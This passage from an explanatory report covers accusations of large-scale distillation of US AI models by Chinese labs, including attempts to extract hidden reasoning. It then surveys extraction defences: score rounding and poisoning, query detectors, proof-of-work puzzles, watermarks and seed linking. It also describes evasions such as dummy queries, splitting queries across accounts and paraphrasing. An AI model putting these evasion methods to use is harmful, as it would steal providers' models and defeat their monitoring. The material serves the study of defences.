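OpenAI's accusation concerns reasoning that it hides from users. Some providers return only a model's final answer because its full reasoning would help others reproduce its abilities. OpenAI says the activity began in early July, peaked on July 24 and 25, and had stopped by July 28. The 16,000 requests were attempts, which OpenAI describes as "not necessarily successful". Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* adds that OpenAI later found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts. Tom's Hardware reports that in early July, independent researchers had also recovered hidden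 reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The researchers could no longer do so after the providers acknowledged their findings.

The six companies in the agencies' warning are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knows about it. A White House memorandum in April had made a similar accusation against "foreign entities, principally based in China", according to CNAS (2026), a US think tank that supports action against the practice.

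### Denials and doubts

In July, Moonshot denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation, but the agencies allege in their warning that it used "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment.

The accusers have published little of the evidence behind their attributions. Anthropic says it identified the three laboratories with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, observations by other companies, but its post does not reproduce this evidence. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. OpenAI is also unsure whether everyone involved belonged to one group.

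Even if the attributions are correct, the number of exchanges does not measure how much a rival's model improved. Moonshot released K3 on July 16, according to Business Today, so the requests that OpenAI counted on July 24 and 25 came too late to help train it and could have contributed only to later models. Activity in early July could have helped train K3, but OpenAI describes its volume as low.

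The dates in the agencies' warning are also inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August of that year. GPT-5 therefore cannot have helped to train the original R1, though the agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of obtaining data through distillation. That objection would be reasonable if DeepSeek relied heavily on such data, but it does not show how much DeepSeek used.

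Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations. In February, it used them to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Its June letter asked Congress to close gaps in those restrictions and penalise Chinese laboratories responsible for distillation, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The article also reports that music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which Anthropic defends as fair use.

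The accusers object only to unauthorised distillation. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Chinese companies are not the only ones to have trained on a competitor's outputs. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models, according to an OpenAI announcement cited in Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

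## Can a provider leak less without making its answers useless?

A provider can make exact extraction much harder by rounding its scores, and its answers remain almost as useful. Preventing someone from training a copy on those answers is more difficult. The defences researchers have tested either worsen the answers honest users receive or work only against copiers who query in particular ways. A copier with suitable data and many accounts can get around most of these defences.

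### Returning less

Rounding hinders exact extraction because a copier who solves for weights relies on tiny differences between outputs. In the earlier two-neuron example, steps of 0.01 from a kink changed the output by 0.06 and 0.03, which gave a weight ratio of 2 to 1. If the target rounds its output to one decimal place, the changes become 0.1 and 0.0, and the second weight appears to be zero.

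Rounding a score to two decimals changes the training gradient on that class's logit by at most 0.005. The copies in *Knockoff Nets* therefore lost only about 1% of their accuracy when trained on rounded scores, and in the 2016 tests rounded scores were still far more useful for copying than labels alone.

Removing the scores altogether hinders training a copy more, but how much depends on the task. Without scores, the *Knockoff Nets* copies kept 76 to 84% of their accuracy. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) found in *PRADA* that, for classifiers of digits and traffic signs, switching from scores to labels barely changed how often the copy agreed with the target, but made adversarial examples built on the copy less likely to fool the target.

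When a provider reveals less in each answer, copiers usually send more queries. Even exact extraction is still possible when the provider returns only labels, though it has taken billions of queries for small networks.

### What users lose without scores

Some users need to know how sure a classifier is. Suppose a clinic runs 1,000 scans through a classifier that gives 800 a score of 0.98 and the other 200 a score of 0.70. If the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right, it makes about 16 mistakes in the first group and 60 in the second. A doctor who rechecks the 200 doubtful scans and gets them all right reduces the mistakes from about 76 to 16. If the provider returned only labels, the clinic couldn't tell which scans were doubtful, and rechecking 200 at random would leave about 61 mistakes.

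The clinic also couldn't check the calibration, which requires comparing scores with outcomes. An outside auditor has a similar problem. A lender's model might reject everyone who scores below 0.5, with applicants from one group typically scoring 0.49 and those from another 0.10. The labels would be "no" for both, so the auditor would miss a large difference in how the model treats the groups.

Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022) make this objection to withholding scores in *How to Steer Your Adversary*. At the time, OpenAI's API returned 2% of the available scores and AI21 Studio, another language-model service, returned 0.03%.

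A provider could compromise by returning the label with a mark that shows whether its score is above 0.9. The mark adds at most one bit to each answer and would let the clinic pick out its doubtful scans. The clinic could not use it to check calibration in detail, and it would give an exact copier a second boundary to follow, where the top score equals 0.9.

### Altering the scores

Other defences return a full set of scores but change them to mislead anyone who trains on them. Suppose the target gives a photograph the scores in the first row below, and the unfinished copy gives it 0.45 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.25 for fox. The last column shows how training would push the copy's three logits, calculated as the returned scores minus the copy's scores.

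| Answer used for training | Cat | Dog | Fox | Push on cat, dog, fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | +0.15, 0, −0.15 |
| Altered scores | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.05, 0, +0.05 |
| Top label of either | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.55, −0.30, −0.25 |

The provider has moved 0.20 from cat to fox. The label is still "cat", but training now pushes the copy away from cat and towards fox. A copier who discards the scores and trains on the top label avoids this effect, because the change in scores leaves the label the same. To mislead this copier, the provider would have to return wrong labels, which would mislead honest users too.

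The main defences of this kind differ in how they choose the altered scores. Lee and colleagues' reverse sigmoid (2018) distorts the scores with a function that can turn different true scores into the same answer, so the copier can't reliably undo it. Orekondy and colleagues' prediction poisoning (2020) looks for scores that turn the copy's training step as far as possible from the direction the true scores would give. The provider can't see the copy, so it calculates the step on a stand-in network. This takes a separate calculation for every class, which is impractical for a language model, where each of tens of thousands of tokens is a class.

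Mazeika and colleagues greatly reduced the computation needed. The provider first chooses a harmful direction for the copy's weights, then works out how strongly each class's score pushes the weights that way. If the answer may change by at most ε in total (0.4 in the table), the provider adds ε/2 to the class with the strongest push and takes a total of ε/2 from the classes with the weakest. Mazeika and colleagues proved that no other change within the limit pushes the weights further in the chosen direction. The extra computation is about the same as running the network three more times, regardless of the number of classes.

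The defences were tested on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.0% accuracy, against a copier who had photographs of the same ten kinds of object. The table gives the copy's error rate, so higher numbers mean better protection.

| Defence | Scores change by 0.5 on average | Target loses 1 point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 9.3% | not comparable |
| Prediction poisoning | 9.5% | 12.6% |
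| Gradient redirection | 15.5% | 16.4% |

Even with the best defence, the copy was right about 84% of the time. An average change of 0.5 is also large, since it moves a quarter of the total probability to the wrong classes. With an average change of 0.1, gradient redirection raised the copy's error to only 9.5%. The reverse sigmoid has no comparable figure in the last column because it hardly affects the target's accuracy until the average change exceeds 1.0, by which point the scores are of little use.

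Mazeika and colleagues also tried a copier who trained only on the top labels. This copier usually did worse than one who trained on the altered scores, but did better when the provider altered them heavily. So a provider that keeps its labels correct gains little by distorting the scores beyond a certain point, because the copier can train on the labels instead. The clinic would be worse off than if it received only labels, because it might trust a distorted score.

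Adaptive misinformation, a 2020 defence by Kariyappa and Qureshi, gives misleading answers only to inputs that look unfamiliar. Mazeika and colleagues tested it on a classifier of bird species. When the copier sent unrelated photographs, the defence raised the copy's error from 41.3% to 64.7% and lowered the target's accuracy by one point. The error rose less, from 40.3% to 53.8%, when the copier sent photographs of birds. Stronger settings also harm honest users, whose inputs can look unfamiliar too. In *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), which tested a label-only attack against this defence, the protected CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from 91.56% to 85.14% at the strongest setting.

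### Watching for suspicious queries

A provider can also leave its answers unchanged and look for customers who query like copiers. PRADA, a detector by Juuti and colleagues, measures the distance from each new input to the nearest earlier input from the same customer that the target put in the same class. For ordinary inputs, these distances roughly follow a bell curve, and PRADA raises an alarm when they stop resembling one. A copier who alters images by a fixed amount produces a spike instead. The 2016 attack, for example, moves each pixel by 0.1, so if all 784 pixels of a digit change, the new image is exactly 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the old one.

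On the digit classifier, it detected this attack after 120 queries, 20 after the copier began altering the 100 starting images. It raised no false alarms in simulations of honest customers. The traffic-sign classifier was harder to protect. An attack that altered images in larger steps went undetected at the first setting. A stricter setting detected it after 440 queries but also raised many false alarms when a simulated car sent a series of pictures of each sign it approached.

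A copier can hide the spike by adding dummy queries that restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes at least 3 to 10 dummies for every attack query. One attack on the digit classifier needed 14,274 dummies to hide 1,600 useful queries. A copier who has real photographs may not need dummies. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports that PRADA doesn't detect attacks that use only natural images.

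Spreading the queries over several accounts is easier still. PRADA needs about 100 queries from an account before it can test the distances, so a copier could split 1,600 queries among 16 accounts and never be tested. Real campaigns may be spread almost as thinly. The figures Anthropic alleged in February 2026 average about 670 exchanges per account.

### Charging for revealing answers

Dziedzic and colleagues make suspicious customers do extra computing instead of blocking them. Before releasing an answer, the provider sends a puzzle that the customer's computer can solve only by trial and error. It must find a piece of text that a standard scrambling function, called a hash, turns into a number starting with k zero bits. This takes 2^k attempts on average, or about a million for k = 20, but the provider can check the solution with one calculation.

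The puzzle's difficulty depends on how much the customer's queries have revealed. To estimate this, the provider trains many extra models on separate parts of its training data (50 of them for CIFAR-10) and has them vote on each input. The answer reveals little about the training data if nearly all the models agree, and more if they are split. The provider adds up these amounts for each customer and sets harder puzzles the further the total gets from what it expects of an honest customer.

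| Queries to the CIFAR-10 target | Number | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| Ordinary test images, with MixMatch | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 6.6 hours | 64.0% |
| Generated images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.15% |

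The first row represents an honest customer, who waits 23% longer. The copier with the best data, who makes the best copy, waits about 24% longer, because both send the same kind of image. The defence mainly penalises copiers who lack suitable images. Even 6.6 hours of computing would cost a determined company little, and it could divide the 34 days among many machines.

Honest customers with unusual inputs, such as scans of a rare disease, would presumably face harder puzzles too. Fake accounts are also a problem here, because the puzzles get harder as each account's total grows, so an attacker can keep them easier by splitting queries across accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the difficulty separately for each query, which would remove the benefit of splitting, but they left this for future work.

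### What watching queries cannot guarantee

Karchmer (2022) studied whether any defence that only observes queries could be provably secure. He calls such a defence complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it stops copiers before they succeed.

One way to prove a defence secure is to have it accept only queries that look like those of honest customers. A copier would then learn no more than it could from ordinary inputs labelled with the target model's answers. If learning the target from such examples is computationally infeasible, the defence is secure. But most useful models don't seem to meet this condition, because their owners trained them on similar labelled examples.

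Karchmer also proved that the two goals can conflict. If a strong form of a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient defence of this kind can be both complete and sound for targets that a decision tree of moderate size can compute. The assumption, called learning parity with noise, is that simple yes-or-no equations become very hard to solve when a few of the answers are wrong. If it holds, a copier can disguise carefully chosen queries as random ones, much as encryption makes a message look random, and use a pattern in them that the provider can't detect.

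The theorem means that a detector that catches known attacks may still miss new ones. But it covers only certain simple targets, so it doesn't show that every detector fails on every neural network. It also doesn't cover defences that change the answers.

### Ten defences for language models

Since the 2024 attacks on language models' last layers, providers have restricted the scores they return, but customers still need the text. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) compares ways of protecting that text. The benchmark covers six attacks and ten defences, with a standard budget of 1,000 queries. In most tests of the defences, the target was Qwen2.5-72B and the copy started from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

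The main tests of the defences include only three of the six attacks. SeqKD trains the copy on the target's answers to a fixed pool of prompts, most of them taken from real conversations. SODA uses the same pool but also trains the copy to prefer the target's answers to its own. QEDKS generates prompts from templates and adds follow-up questions.

Three of the defences change the text to make it less useful for training. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) favours words that should increase a copy's errors, DOGe adjusts the target's output layer, and Trace Rewriting rewrites each answer before releasing it. The table shows the copies' average accuracy on six standard tests.

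| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |

The largest reduction was 3.5 percentage points, and in two cases the copy did slightly better with the defence. Most of the other differences were below one point and may be noise.

However, copying may have brought little gain in this benchmark, leaving the defences little to prevent. In a separate experiment with Llama models, SeqKD copies were 60.70% accurate after 100 queries and 60.54% after 10,000, which suggests that most of their ability came from the model they started with. A test in which copying brings large gains would show more clearly whether the defences work. The benchmark also measured only the copies, so it doesn't show how much the altered text would bother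 an honest user.

Three more defences check batches of 50 prompts for signs of copying. MMD and SEAT flagged every QEDKS batch and none of the four ordinary ones. Against SeqKD, whose prompts come mostly from real users, MMD flagged none of the 20 batches and SEAT flagged one. PRADA, adapted to text, flagged one SeqKD batch, no QEDKS batches and one ordinary batch. The false-alarm rates are very uncertain with only four ordinary batches, but the results fit the pattern seen with images, where detectors catch artificial queries but miss natural ones.

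The remaining four defences try to prove copying afterwards rather than prevent it. Three hide a statistical signal, or watermark, in the text and test the suspected copy for it. One of these, Radioactivity, found extremely strong evidence of its watermark in the QEDKS copy, with a p-value (the probability of so strong a signal arising by chance) of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. But a copy trained on text without the watermark gave almost the same value, 2.6 × 10⁻⁸, so the test could have led to a false accusation. The fourth defence, DuFFin, compares a suspect's answers with the target's, but it gave its highest score to a model that the researchers had not trained on the target's answers.

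Liu and colleagues also tested copiers who rewrite the text to remove a watermark. Paraphrasing the answers before training lowered the accuracy of a SeqKD copy from 58.05% to 56.05% in the Radioactivity test, and translating them into French and back lowered it to 48.62%. Rewriting weakened the watermark signal, but the p-value was already 0.309 without rewriting, far too high to be evidence of a watermark. The experiment therefore shows that rewriting can make a copy less accurate, but gives little evidence about whether it defeats a watermark that works.

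### Giving different accounts the same luck

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a defence against copiers who use many accounts. A language model chooses its words with the help of random numbers, which depend on a starting value called a seed. The method controls the seeds and changes nothing else.

The provider sorts prompts into groups with similar meanings and counts how many prompts each account has sent in each group. The group and the count determine the seed. If one account asks the same mathematics question ten times, the count changes each time, so the user gets ten independently generated answers and can't notice any difference from normal service. If a copier asks it once from each of ten new accounts, every count is one, so the copier pays for ten answers but receives the same one each time.

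Independent examples matter because the error from learning on a limited sample typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. Suppose 50 accounts send 20,000 queries each. In the simplest version of the method, which ignores prompts, the million answers contain only 20,000 different ones. The theoretical limit on this error is then √50 times (about 7 times) as large as it would be with a million independent answers.

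The researchers tested the method with a large Qwen model as the target. They wrote ten versions of each training question and trained smaller models on the answers. To imitate imperfect sorting, they gave similar prompts the same seed only 70% of the time. The last column shows how much of the usual improvement the smaller models still gained.

| Test | Copy's starting model | Before copying | Normal answers | Linked answers | Gain kept |
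|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.59% | 73.39% | 62.72% | 64% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.70% | 73.16% | 60.13% | 74% |
| MATH (harder problems) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.54% | 28.18% | 22.47% | 61% |
| MATH (harder problems) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.20% | 32.66% | 27.57% | 81% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.70% | 71.95% | 65.20% | 56% |

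The copies lost between a fifth and just under half of their improvement, a much clearer effect than any of the text-altering defences had in the October benchmark. The two experiments used different models, prompts and budgets, so the comparison is only rough. The drawback is that people with a legitimate reason to use many accounts, such as researchers running large evaluations, would get less varied answers. Diao and colleagues suggest giving them separate access.

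A copier who knows about the method could send all ten versions of a question from one account and use different accounts for different questions. Each account would still send the same number of queries, but the answers to each question would be independent again. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that grouping similar prompts this way would weaken the defence, though they think it is hard to find out exactly how the provider sorts prompts. However, a copier who wrote the ten versions already knows that they belong together. The method also does less against a broad campaign, whose prompts fall into many groups, and it has no effect when the model always picks the most likely word, because there is no randomness to control.
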